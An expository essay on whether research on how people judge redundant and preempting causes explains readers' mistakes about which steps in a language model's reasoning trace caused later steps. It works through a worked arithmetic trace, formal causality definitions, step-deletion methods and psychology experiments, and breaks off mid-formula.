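# Does the psychology of overdetermination and preemption predict which steps people misread as causes in AI reasoning traces?

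## What does it mean for one step of a reasoning trace to cause a later one?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. People read these traces to find out how a model reached its answer or to watch for signs of misbehavior. Both uses depend on knowing which earlier sentences made a difference to which later ones, and readers often get this wrong. Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty with ordinary events that have redundant causes or in which one cause cuts off another, and their findings might explain some of the readers' mistakes. Testing this requires first defining what it means for one sentence in a trace to make a difference to a later one.

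A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each one, it processes the question and everything written so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and either takes the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Each token therefore depends on all the previous ones, as *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out. The same is true of whole sentences, which *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) treats as the steps of a trace. Given the question q, the model draws step n from the distribution p(step n | q, step 1, …, step n−1).

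"Depends on" is loose here. In the formula, every earlier step is available to every later one, but any particular step may have had no effect.

Take a question about 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens: how many pens are there? Suppose the trace runs like this:

- Step 1: "3 × 4 = 12."
- Step 2: "So 12 pens are in boxes."
- Target step: "12 + 5 = 17."

The target step is the later step whose causes are in question, and steps 1 and 2 are the candidate causes. A reader will naturally look for where the 12 came from, which is a question about logic. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) separate that from the question of what the model's prediction relied on. To assess logical dependence, they look for a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question posed to the model, is enough to derive the target. The pens trace has two such sets, because either step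 supplies the 12 on its own. To assess what the model relied on, they measure how much the earlier text informs its prediction of the target. A model can rely on a sentence that is logically irrelevant to the target or ignore a relevant one.

### The but-for test

The usual way to find out whether something made a difference is to ask what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces this idea to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973. Lawyers call it the but-for test, since the outcome would not have occurred but for the cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." This is easy to do with a reasoning trace, because a researcher can delete a candidate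 step, run the model again, and see whether the target step changes.

The test works well for joint causation, where two causes are both necessary. The Court's example is a collision that happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The cars wouldn't have collided if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. In the pens question, the model likewise needs both the sentence about the boxes and the sentence about the loose pens to arrive at 12 + 5.

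The but-for test runs into trouble when causes are redundant. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Almost everyone would still call her throw the cause, and people's judgments often depart from the test in this way.

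This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup, which operates only if that cause is missing, would otherwise have produced it. If both stones instead hit at the same instant, each hard enough to break the glass, the case is one of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and active and each would have been enough alone. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, distinguishes the two by symmetry. In overdetermination both events are related to the outcome in the same way, while in preemption only one of them causes it.

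The pens trace can have both kinds of redundancy at once. Deleting either step 1 or step 2 leaves the target unchanged, because the other step still supplies the 12. Deleting both may also leave it unchanged, because the question still mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens and the model can work out the 12 again, perhaps without writing anything down. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that once a model has processed the text so far, it has formed a latent prediction of the next step and the reasoning to follow. This seems safe to assume for a sum as easy as 3 × 4. How much redundancy real traces contain is an empirical question, though *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect.

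### The pens trace as equations

Structural equations make this exact. Each event has a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and an equation gives each variable's value in terms of the variables that influence it. To work out what would have happened if an event had gone differently, we set its variable by hand, ignore its equation, and compute the other variables from their equations.

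Let S1 and S2 stand for the presence of steps 1 and 2, R for the model recomputing the 12, and T for the appearance of "12 + 5 = 17". Then

T = S1 or S2 or R

R = not S1 and not S2

In the actual trace S1 = 1, S2 = 1, R = 0 and T = 1. Here are the possible deletions:

| Change to the trace | S1 | S2 | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
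| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete both and block the recomputation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting text alone never turns T into 0, so by the but-for test neither step 1 nor step 2 is a cause of the target, and neither is the pair. The test does worse here than in ordinary overdetermination. With two stones and no backup, removing both throws would have saved the bottle, so the pair would count as a cause.

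The equations also don't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. "S1 or S2" fits both a model that draws the 12 from both steps (overdetermination) and a model that reads only step 2 but would have used step 1 if step 2 were missing (preemption). Every deletion in the table would give the same result in either case. Halpern makes the same complaint about the simplest description of Suzy and Billy, "the bottle shatters if either throws", which doesn't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. Doing so takes extra variables for whose stone hit the bottle.

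### Holding other things fixed

The remedy is to apply the but-for test under special conditions. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, count an event as a cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome depends on the event under some setting of the other variables, even if that setting did not actually occur. They also require that the cause contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise "lighting a match and sneezing" could count as a cause of a forest fire.

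Without a further restriction, this would count far too many events as causes. If we suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, which would then count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a sufficiency condition. With the candidate cause in place, the outcome must still occur when we apply only part of the special setting, and also when we return any variables on the route from cause to outcome to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If we remove Suzy's throw, keep Billy's, and return "Billy's stone hits the bottle" to its actual value, which is no, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw passes, because with Billy's throw removed, the bottle shatters exactly when Suzy throws.

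In the pens example, if we set S2 = 0 and R = 0, T is 1 when S1 is 1 and 0 when S1 is 0. The sufficiency condition also holds, since S1 = 1 guarantees T = 1 whatever else happens. Step 1 is therefore a cause of the target, and the same argument with the steps swapped shows that step 2 is too.

Halpern's later version is stricter about the special conditions. One may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw is still a cause: hold "Billy's stone hits" at its actual value of 0, take away Suzy's throw, and nothing breaks the bottle. No choice of variables to freeze does the same for Billy. But step 1 of the pens trace no longer counts as a cause by itself. S2 was actually 1, so setting it to 0 while testing S1 is off limits, and while S2 is 1 the target appears regardless. What one may do is change both steps together and freeze R at its actual value of 0. Then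 T = 0. The cause is the pair, S1 = 1 and S2 = 1, and step 1 is one part of that joint cause. (This differs from joint causation, in which each event is a full cause on both definitions. Halpern sees it as arguably an advantage that the later version tells the two patterns apart.)

Both definitions yield a cause only if R is a separate variable. If the equation for T includes the recomputation instead, T = 1 whatever the values of S1 and S2. No variable is then left to hold fixed, so neither definition yields a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this sensitivity to the choice of model. They hold that every causal claim is relative to a model, and that the argument should be about which model describes the situation better.

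Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sees no reason why one person's causal role should depend on options that another person never took. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's later definition, Jane is not part of the cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given nothing, but she is part of it if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. People who experiment on traces face a version of this problem, because they have to choose whether to delete a step or replace it with another sentence.

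Philosophers also disagree about whether redundant causes count individually or only as a group. Schaffer argues that they count individually. When two vandals each throw a rock at a window, knowing about one throw is enough to predict that the window will break, that throw explains the breakage, and a judge would not excuse the vandal because somebody else threw too. D. H. Mellor objected that the second rock had already made the breakage certain, so the first could not have raised its probability. Schaffer replies that cases of preemption show that causes needn't raise probabilities. If a vandal with a weak arm throws and this stops a stronger one from throwing, the window is less likely to break, but the weaker vandal's throw can still break it. The reply seems right, but it makes causes harder to find by experiment, because experiments on traces usually measure changes in probability.

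### Fixed text and rewritten text

Deleting a step can mean two different things, depending on what happens to the text that came after it.

Levy and colleagues delete one earlier step, leave all the others word for word, and have the model write the target step again, always choosing the most likely token so that the output doesn't vary by chance. A second language model then rates how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or lower counts as a change, and 8 or higher as no change. If the target changed, they say the deleted step has a direct causal relation to it.

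For the pens trace, this means deleting "3 × 4 = 12" and keeping "So 12 pens are in boxes." The target still appears, so the test labels step 1 as having no influence. A reader who picked step 1 as a cause would be wrong by this test but right by Halpern and Pearl's definition. The method keeps step 2 in place and leaves the model free to recompute. Showing the role of step 1 would require removing step 2 and blocking the recomputation.

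Step 2 can't be tested in the trace as it stands. Levy and colleagues exclude the step immediately before the target, because if a model's last sentence is removed, the model will write it again. Adding a filler sentence between step 2 and the target, such as "Now add the loose pens", would make the test possible, and step 2 would presumably also show no influence.

The alternative is to let the model rewrite everything after the deletion. Bogdan and colleagues use a procedure called resampling, in which they cut a trace just before a given sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations that open with a sentence of different meaning and compare them with continuations in which the original sentence stayed. The effect on a later target step is the difference between the two groups in the probability that a sentence with the target's meaning appears.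 Lewis had already adapted the but-for test to chancy events in much this way. In his version, the outcome depends on the cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause, though how much lower is a matter of judgement.

The two procedures can disagree about the same step, for example when step 2 appears only if step 1 does (S2 = S1) and we leave out the recomputation. Deleting step 1 then changes nothing if the later text stays fixed. If the later text is rewritten, step 2 and the 12 disappear too, so step 1 is a but-for cause. When we include the recomputation, step 1 again fails the but-for test, but Halpern's later definition, with R frozen at 0, now makes step 1 a cause on its own and step 2 no part of a cause.

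Bogdan and colleagues distinguish a sentence's total effect from its direct effect. Resampling measures the total effect, which includes what the sentence does through the sentences in between. To isolate the direct effect, they leave the text unchanged, block the model from attending to one sentence, and measure how its predictions for each later sentence shift. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only .20, rising to .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding distinction for causal models in general, between recomputing everything downstream of a change and holding some of the intermediate variables at their actual values.

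When a model rewrites the rest of a trace after a step is deleted, it may restore the step. For example, it can write "3 × 4 = 12" again two sentences after the deletion. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the content stays away, and count the attempts as a measure of the step's resilience. They then estimate the step's effect from only those continuations in which nothing similar appears later. This rules out a written backup, but it can't rule out a calculation the model does without writing it down, and a model hardly needs to write down 3 × 4.

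## How do people judge whether one event made a difference to another?

A researcher can delete a step from a trace and have the model rewrite what follows, but someone who only reads the trace has to imagine the result. Psychologists have studied how people do this with simpler systems, mostly colliding billiard balls. The most detailed account is *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021). In their model, people decide whether one thing caused another by imagining how the scene would have unfolded without the candidate cause and checking whether the outcome changes.

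The model tries to reconcile two older views. Dependence theories, which include the but-for test, define causation by whether the outcome would have differed without the cause. Process theories define it by whether something physical, such as a force, passed from the cause to the effect. Earlier experiments supported both. Gerstenberg and colleagues recount a series of experiments by Shultz (1982), in which adults and children gave much weight to whether there was a plausible mechanism and little to information such as the timing of events. In an experiment by Chang (2009), a toy train knocked over a house of cards after someone either pushed the train or opened a gate that would have stopped it. Only the push transmits force to the cards, yet people rated both actions as equally causal. Ratings dropped when a second train coming from the other side would have knocked the cards down anyway.

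### Running the scene without the cause

In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) lists what a person needs to judge whether one event made a difference to another: a mental model of how the system works, the ability to change something in that model, and the ability to work out what would follow.

Suppose a gray ball hits a red ball, and the red ball goes through a gate. To judge whether the gray ball caused this, people imagine the red ball rolling on alone. They can't work out its path exactly, so the model adds noise. Starting when the collision would have happened, it changes the red ball's direction by a small random amount at every time step, so each simulation ends slightly differently. In Gerstenberg's example, the red ball misses the gate in three out of four simulations, so the model assigns a 75% probability that the gray ball caused it to go through.

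To write this as a formula, let e be what actually happened, e′ what happens in the imagined version, and "scene" everything the person saw. For a candidate cause C,

whether(C) = P(e′ ≠ e | scene, remove C)

In the example, whether(gray ball) = 0.75. This is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes or no. Something that scores high is a whether-cause, meaning that its removal would have changed whether the outcome occurred.

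A cause can also affect the manner in which something happens. Write Δe for the outcome in fine detail, including exactly where and when the ball crossed the line. Then

how(C) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | scene, change C slightly)

For billiard balls, "change" means shifting the ball's starting position slightly, and the score is always 0 or 1. A ball that scores 1 is a how-cause. In practice, how-causes are the balls that passed force to the target, directly or through another ball, so the formula expresses the process theorists' idea as a counterfactual. The idea also applies outside physics. If Sarah helps John study for an exam he would have passed anyway, her help affects how well he does but not whether he passes.

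The last two aspects apply the whether-test to an altered scene:

sufficient(C) = whether(C), computed with all other candidate causes removed

robust(C) = whether(C), computed with all other candidate causes slightly changed

If two balls hit a third at the same time and either would have sent it through the gate, the third ball still goes through when one of them is removed, so both have whether-scores near 0. But once one is gone, the other determines whether the third ball goes through, so both have sufficiency scores near 1. Robustness is how little a cause depended on circumstances. For example, a golfer's putt is a robust cause if the ball would also have dropped in other wind conditions.

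A person's overall judgment is a weighted sum:

responsibility(C) = α + D(C) × [β₁ whether(C) + β₂ how(C) + β₃ sufficient(C) + β₄ robust(C)]

D(C) is the probability that removing C would have changed any detail of the outcome. An event that made no difference receives only the baseline α. The theory doesn't fix the weights, so Gerstenberg and colleagues estimate them from people's ratings.

The filter suits billiard balls better than text. Removing a ball that hit the target changes at least the timing or position of what follows, but removing a sentence can leave a later sentence identical word for word, as with "12 + 5 = 17" in the pens trace. Step 1 would then fail the filter, even if the model took the 12 from it. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some causes make no difference even to the fine details, and that handling them would require removing several causes at once. They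 didn't need to do this for their clips, which include no such case.

### Do people actually simulate?

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 clips and rated whether the red ball would have gone through the gate if the gray ball hadn't been there. Another 41 rated whether the gray ball caused the red ball to go through, prevented it, or did neither. The two groups' average ratings were almost perfectly correlated (r = .96). For example, when the gray ball hit a red ball that was about to enter the gate anyway, the first group was sure the outcome would have been the same without the gray ball, and the second group gave the gray ball a low rating as a cause.

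This doesn't prove that people used counterfactuals, because the clips also differed in what actually happened, and people might have been responding to that. The next experiment therefore used pairs of clips in which the balls moved in the same way. In one pair, the gray ball hits the red ball, which then goes through the gate without touching a nearby brick. The brick's position differs between the clips, so that without the collision it would have blocked the red ball in one but not in the other. People gave the gray ball a high causal rating when the brick would have blocked the red ball and a much lower one when it wouldn't. Ratings differed in the same way when the only difference between the clips was whether a teleporter was on or off. People had only just learned how the teleporter worked, so they could evidently run a simulation with a new rule.

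All 82 participants in that experiment gave both kinds of rating. The two sets of ratings correlated at .99 among those who answered the counterfactual questions first and at .92 among those who gave causal ratings first. The second group gave the gray ball somewhat more credit in some clips where the red ball would have gone in anyway. They may have been attending more to how the red ball went in. But they also hadn't yet seen the replays, shown after each counterfactual question, with the gray ball removed. Readers of reasoning traces don't get this kind of feedback either, because nobody shows them the trace with a sentence removed.

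More direct evidence comes from people's eye movements. Earlier studies had only people's own reports of how they made their judgments, according to MIT News. *Eye-tracking causality*, by Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017), recorded where participants looked while they watched similar collisions. Some had to say whether the gray ball caused or prevented the outcome, others whether the outcome would have been different without it, and others whether the red ball went through the middle of the gate or missed it completely. Gerstenberg reports that 27% of eye movements landed close to the path the red ball would have taken on its own when participants answered the causal question, compared with 24% for the counterfactual question and 8% for the question about the outcome.

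The instructions for the causal question didn't mention counterfactuals, so people seem to have simulated them spontaneously. The causal question probably prompted people to look along the red ball's path. These eye movements came before the balls collided, so they could also have been ordinary predictions of where the ball was heading, but people who had to report the outcome had a reason to make that prediction too, and they rarely looked there.

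### A chain and a double prevention

With only two balls, the whether-score is enough to predict people's ratings. It fails with three. Gerstenberg and colleagues made 32 clips in which two balls might affect whether a target ball goes through the gate. They had 80 people judge what would have happened without one of the balls, and another 41 rate how responsible each ball was, from 0 to 100. (In a replication with the word "caused" or "prevented" in place of "responsible", the ratings were very similar.)

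In the causal chain, a lead ball hits a stationary middle ball, which hits a stationary target and sends it through the gate. All three are in line, so without the middle ball, the lead ball would have hit the target itself. The middle ball therefore made little difference to whether the target went through the gate, but it affected how the target got there.

In the double prevention clip, the target is rolling toward the gate. A threatening ball is about to knock it off course, but a clearing ball knocks the threatening ball away first. Without the clearing ball, the target would have missed the gate, so the clearing ball is a whether-cause. But it isn't a how-cause, because it never passes any force to the target, and shifting it slightly would not change the target's path.

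| Clip and ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Predicted from whether alone | Predicted from all three | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, lead ball | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 74 | 87 | 79 |
| Chain, middle ball | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 46 | 59 |
| Double prevention, clearing ball | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 34 | 39 |
| Double prevention, threatening ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 11 | 3 |

A model that uses only the whether-score predicts ratings of 65 for the clearing ball and 45 for the middle ball, but people gave them 39 and 59. Adding the how-score corrects the order. With all three scores, the fitted equation is roughly 11 + 29 × whether + 25 × how + 32 × sufficient, so the predicted rating for the middle ball is 11 + 29 × 0.34 + 25 ≈ 46. Over all 32 clips, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at .61 with the whether-score alone, .82 with the how-score added and .87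 with sufficiency as well. Gerstenberg and colleagues left out robustness because it was almost the same as the whether-score in these clips (r = .93).

*How, whether, why*, an earlier paper by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues on the same clips, counted a cause as sufficient if the outcome would still have happened with the other candidate causes removed. By that definition the clearing ball was sufficient, even though the outcome would have happened without it once the threatening ball was gone. The 2021 definition avoids this by also requiring that the outcome not happen when the candidate itself is removed too.

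The clearing ball's average rating was 39, but some people rated it close to zero and others rated it highly. They may have put different weights on whether and how, although some also doubted that the target would have missed without it. The wording of the question could matter too. Gerstenberg describes a version of the model in which "affected" applies to any whether-cause or how-cause, "enabled" requires a whether-cause, and "caused" requires both. This version accurately predicted which of these expressions people chose to describe a clip. If it is right, people should name more sentences of a trace when asked which ones "affected" a later sentence than when asked which ones "caused" it.

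### Can forces do the work instead?

Phillip Wolff's 2007 force dynamics model explains causal judgments without imagined alternatives. As Gerstenberg and colleagues describe it, every causal event involves an agent that acts, a patient it acts on, and an end state. Suppose a toy boat is drifting on a pool and fans blow it into a cone. In the model, the fans "caused" the boat to hit the cone if it wasn't already heading there, but "enabled" it to if it was and the fans blew from behind. Each verb corresponds to an arrangement of forces, and in several experiments these arrangements accurately predicted which verb people chose.

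The brick and teleporter clips are a serious problem for this view. The forces are identical within each pair, so a model based only on forces has to predict the same judgment for both clips, but people judged them differently. In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas found the same kind of effect in a pinball-like game. A flipper at the top sends a ball to the right, where another flipper sends it into a winning bucket. A third flipper, on the left, never touches the ball. When the left flipper pointed toward a bucket, the player would have won even if the top flipper had sent the ball left. People then agreed less strongly that the player won because the top flipper sent the ball right (4.95 on a scale from 1 to 9) than when the left flipper pointed away from a bucket (7.11).

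Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht made a concession in 2010 when they extended the model to absences. Absences can't push anything, so they added "virtual" forces that would have existed if something had been different. They still hold that people don't need counterfactuals to judge simple cases, and perception seems to support them. When we see one ball hit another and set it moving, we see the causation at once and don't notice ourselves imagining anything. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that the simulation may be very easy in such a case, because a stationary ball that nobody hits stays where it is, and the viewer has already seen it at rest. That could be true, but it would be hard to tell such a quick simulation from no simulation at all.

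Quick impressions and considered judgments can also disagree. In an experiment by Wolff and Shepard (2013), people watched an animation of someone hitting a fire hydrant just as a town's lights went out. Almost everyone felt for a moment that the blow had caused the blackout, and most concluded on reflection that it hadn't.

Force does affect people's causal judgments. Gerstenberg and colleagues tested a model built from ten clues that the psychologist Peter White proposed, all about what actually happened, such as the balls' speeds and whether they touched. The model's correlation with the three-ball ratings was .77, higher than that of the whether-score alone, and the transfer of force was by far its most important clue. A purely dependence-based account would have trouble explaining that, though the brick remains a problem for a purely force-based account.

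### Mandel's objection

David Mandel (2003) questioned the link between causal and counterfactual thinking. His participants read short stories. When asked what caused the outcome, they focused on events that were sufficient for it under the circumstances, but when asked what would have needed to be different to undo it, they focused on events that were necessary for it. If people found causes by mentally undoing events, the two answers should have been the same.

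Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that sufficiency is also a counterfactual notion, since judging it means imagining the scene without the other causes. On their view, Mandel's participants were using different counterfactual tests for different questions. They also object that a written story has to state what would have happened otherwise, so it can't show whether people would have looked for this information themselves.

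The reply works, but it concedes a good deal by accepting that causal judgments differ from answers to the simple question of what would have happened without the cause. Many people would understand a counterfactual theory to be about that question. The reply also makes the theory more flexible, because each extra aspect adds a weight that researchers can adjust to fit the data. To guard against this, Gerstenberg and colleagues estimated how well each version would predict ratings not used to fit it, and the version with whether, how and sufficiency still did best.

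### Many imagined worlds instead of one

Quillien and Lucas agree that people use counterfactuals but disagree about how. They ask why people single out one cause among many, as when they attribute a forest fire to lightning rather than oxygen. They propose that people imagine a range of ways things could have gone and pick the cause most strongly correlated with the outcome across them.

The imagined possibilities are both likely and close to what really happened. To imagine the value of a variable X, a person copies its actual value with probability s, and otherwise draws a value according to how likely it was beforehand. The probability of imagining X = x is therefore

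s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

where δ(x) is 1 if x is what actually happened and 0 if it isn't. The value of s that best fit people's judgments was .73.

In one of their examples, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are colored. One box has 1 green ball out of 10 and the other has 4 blue balls out of 10. She draws green and blue, and wins. With s = .73, people imagine her drawing green with probability .73 + .27 × .1 ≈ .76, and blue with probability .73 + .27 × .4 ≈ .84. Across many imagined rounds, winning correlates at about .75 with drawing green and .58 with drawing blue. The green ball should therefore seem like more of the cause, even though Alice needed both balls to win and a but-for test would treat them the same.

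Quillien and Lucas tested this with a game in which players draw from three urns and need at least two colored balls to win. The chance of a colored ball was 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. When a player had drawn a colored ball from all three, 275 people gave the 50% urn the most credit, at 6.57 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.67 for the 5% urn and 5.20 for the 95% urn. The theory predicts this because in many of the imagined rounds, the 5% urn gives a black ball and the 95% urn gives a colored one, so the 50% urn decides the game. When the player had drawn a black ball from the 95% urn, another 267 people gave the 5% urn more credit than the 50% urn (7.44 against 6.42). The odds were the same as before, so people were imagining variations on the round they had seen rather than simply going by which urn usually matters.

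Both theories can explain double prevention. Quillien and Lucas describe Peter, who is about to catch a falling bottle when Danielle accidentally bumps into him. Her bump and the bottle's breaking don't go together very reliably across the imagined variations, so people are reluctant to say that she caused the bottle to break. They are more willing to say so if she bumped him on purpose, presumably because she would then have found a way to break the bottle in other circumstances too. Gerstenberg gives nearly the same explanation for the effect of intention, which is that intentions make actions more robust causes.

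The causal chain may be harder for Quillien and Lucas's theory to explain. If we describe each ball only as present or absent, the target goes in whenever the lead ball is there, with or without the middle ball. The middle ball's presence then has zero correlation with the outcome, but people gave it 59 out of 100. Describing the outcome in finer detail would help, but that would amount to adding how-causation. The simulation model includes how-causation but not how likely each event was beforehand. Gerstenberg and colleagues admit this and say they didn't need those probabilities for their clips, in which a ball was equally likely to cause the outcome, prevent it or make no difference. The urn results don't all favor Quillien and Lucas's theory either. In another of their experiments, a theory that combines necessity and sufficiency fit people's average ratings better than theirs did (r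 = .98 against .80).

For reasoning traces, the most important difference between the theories is what they assume people know. Quillien and Lucas study cases where people already know all the relevant facts about how the system works and only have to choose among its causes. The simulation model covers people who aren't sure what would have happened without the candidate cause. Readers of a trace usually aren't sure of this either.

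### What the simulation depends on

If a person's model of a system is inaccurate, the outcomes they simulate will be inaccurate too, and so will their causal judgments. Gerstenberg and colleagues state this as a limit of their theory and give the financial crisis as an example. Without an accurate model of the financial system, nobody can find out by simulation whether the fall of Lehman Brothers caused the crisis.

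People can misjudge what would have happened even with billiard balls, where they have a lifetime of experience and can see every object on the screen. In one of the three-ball clips, the target misses the gate, and participants thought it would probably have gone in if one of the other balls hadn't been there. But the remaining ball would still have been in the way, and the target got past it in only about 8% of the model's noisy simulations.

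When the system looks like a person, people use a different kind of model. Gerstenberg reports experiments with animated characters, in which a red one tries to reach a star in time and a blue one can move blocks into or out of its way. People held the blue character more responsible for the red one's success if the red one would have failed without it, but they also considered what the blue character seemed to want. In two clips, the red character would have succeeded anyway, and people gave the blue one less credit in the clip where it seemed to be trying to get in the way. A reasoning trace reads like someone thinking aloud, so readers may well simulate a person, but that may not give them a usable model of a language model.

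To judge whether step 1 of the pens trace made a difference, a reader has to imagine the trace without "3 × 4 = 12" and predict what the model would write. Gerstenberg lists how people choose what to change, such as removing an action or replacing the person who did it, as an open question. In this case, the reader has to decide whether the later sentences stay as they are or the model writes them again, and Levy and colleagues and Bogdan and colleagues chose differently in their experiments. The prediction also depends on how the reader thinks the model works. Someone who pictures a student working on paper might expect the 12 to be lost along with the line that produced it, while someone who knows that the model can recompute the 12 from the question would expect "12 + 5 = 17" to appear anyway. Both might simulate carefully, but only a reader whose picture of the language model is roughly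 accurate can expect to get the right answer.

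## What do people say when causes are redundant or one preempts another?

People can call Suzy's throw the cause while knowing that Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway. Whether something was a cause and whether the outcome would have changed without it are different questions, so an experimenter who asks the first but scores the answers against the second will mark some correct answers as mistakes.

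The difference between these questions hardly matters when there is only one candidate cause, as in the two-ball clips. When causes are redundant, the questions have different answers, so these cases help show what people mean when they call something a cause. The difference also matters in court. *The Relation Between Counterfactual ("But For") and Causal Reasoning* (Spellman and Kincannon, 2001) considers what experimental findings on the subject imply for jurors' decisions.

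### When either cause would have been enough

Among the three-ball clips made by Gerstenberg and colleagues, one shows overdetermination and another shows joint causation. The 41 people who rated responsibility gave the balls in both clips similarly high ratings, although removing one ball would have changed the outcome only in the joint causation clip.

The simulation model's fitted equation shows how this can happen, if we treat each score as 0 or 1. In joint causation, each ball is a whether-cause and a how-cause but isn't sufficient, so the predicted rating is 11 + 29 + 25 = 65. In overdetermination, each ball is a how-cause and sufficient but isn't a whether-cause, so the prediction is 11 + 25 + 32 = 68. The 32 points a redundant ball gets for being sufficient offset the 29 it loses for not being a whether-cause. A version fitted with the whether-score alone would predict 74 for joint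 causation and only 30 for overdetermination.

Most people gave each ball either 50 or 100 in these clips. Presumably, those who chose 50 were dividing the credit, and those who chose 100 were counting each ball as a full cause. The same split appeared in the joint causation clip, where each ball passes the but-for test. So the split may only show that people use the scale in two ways, not that they disagree, as philosophers do, about whether redundant causes count individually or only as a group.

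Separate sliders also don't let people answer "both together", though they may well think in those terms. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) found that people can judge two events as a single combined cause, and that their judgments of the pair aren't just a direct combination of their judgments of each event.

Chang's toy trains seem to point the other way, since people gave an action less credit when a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway. But Chang compared a redundant cause with a sole cause, not with one of two necessary causes. By the billiard-ball equation, a ball that sends the target in with no help and no backup should get 11 + 29 + 25 + 32 = 97, and a redundant one 68. Redundancy should therefore cost a cause some credit but still leave it far above a bystander, which gets 11. (The equation doesn't explain why people rated pushing the train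 and opening the gate equally, since only the push is a how-cause.)

In written stories, redundancy can lower people's ratings of a cause much more. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) studied why people usually see actions as more causal than inactions in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*. In one of their stories, Ned's motorboat starts when he turns the key if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either puts it in that position or finds it there and leaves it alone. People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the boat started because of what he did or didn't do. In the overdetermined version, the boat also starts if the gear is in neutral, and the gear is in neutral. A later experiment used new stories to compare overdetermination directly with joint causation.

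| Stories | Participants | Mean rating, action | Mean rating, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, one cause | 806 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| First set, either cause enough | 806 | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| Second set, both causes needed | 851 | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| Second set, either cause enough | 844 | 3.26 | 4.50 |

People usually rate actions as more causal than inactions, but when either cause alone was enough, they rated inactions higher. Redundancy lowered the ratings of actions by at least three points and those of inactions by less than two. A theory based on force can't easily explain this, because it implies that inactions, which transfer no force, should always be rated lower.

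Henne and colleagues favor an explanation based on a theory by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017). When people imagine that an event didn't happen, they ask whether it was necessary. When they imagine that it did happen but other things were different, they ask whether it was sufficient. A redundant cause is sufficient but not necessary. People find it easier to imagine an action undone than to imagine an action in place of an inaction, so they consider necessity more often for redundant actions than for redundant inactions. Redundancy therefore reduces the causal role they assign to actions more than the role they assign to inactions.

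This fits the ratings, but Henne and colleagues couldn't confirm the step about imagination. When they asked people directly how relevant the alternatives were, the answers didn't differ between stories about an action and stories about an inaction. They suggest people may sample the alternatives without being aware of it.

Another, simpler explanation of the motorboat story is that people may give less credit to a cause added when the outcome is already guaranteed. The gear is already in neutral when Ned moves the motor into the lock position, so he adds a second sufficient condition for starting a boat that would have started anyway. When he leaves the motor alone, both conditions are in place before he arrives.

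Misunderstanding can't explain much of the pattern. In the experiment with the second set of stories, 92% of participants correctly answered a question about what was necessary for the outcome, and excluding the rest didn't change which results were significant.

The two causes are more alike in a lottery experiment from *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019). Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green one from the left box or a blue one from the right. He gets both. The experimenters varied the chance of drawing each color from 10% to 100%, and 1,013 people rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that choosing the green ball caused Joe to win.

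People gave the green ball more credit the likelier it had been, and slightly less the likelier the blue ball had been. When Joe needed both balls to win, the effect of the green ball's own probability went the other way, and a rare green ball got more credit than a common one. If people imagine each possibility as often as it would really occur, the theory by Icard and colleagues gives

rating(green) = Pr(no green) × necessary(green) + Pr(green) × sufficient(green)

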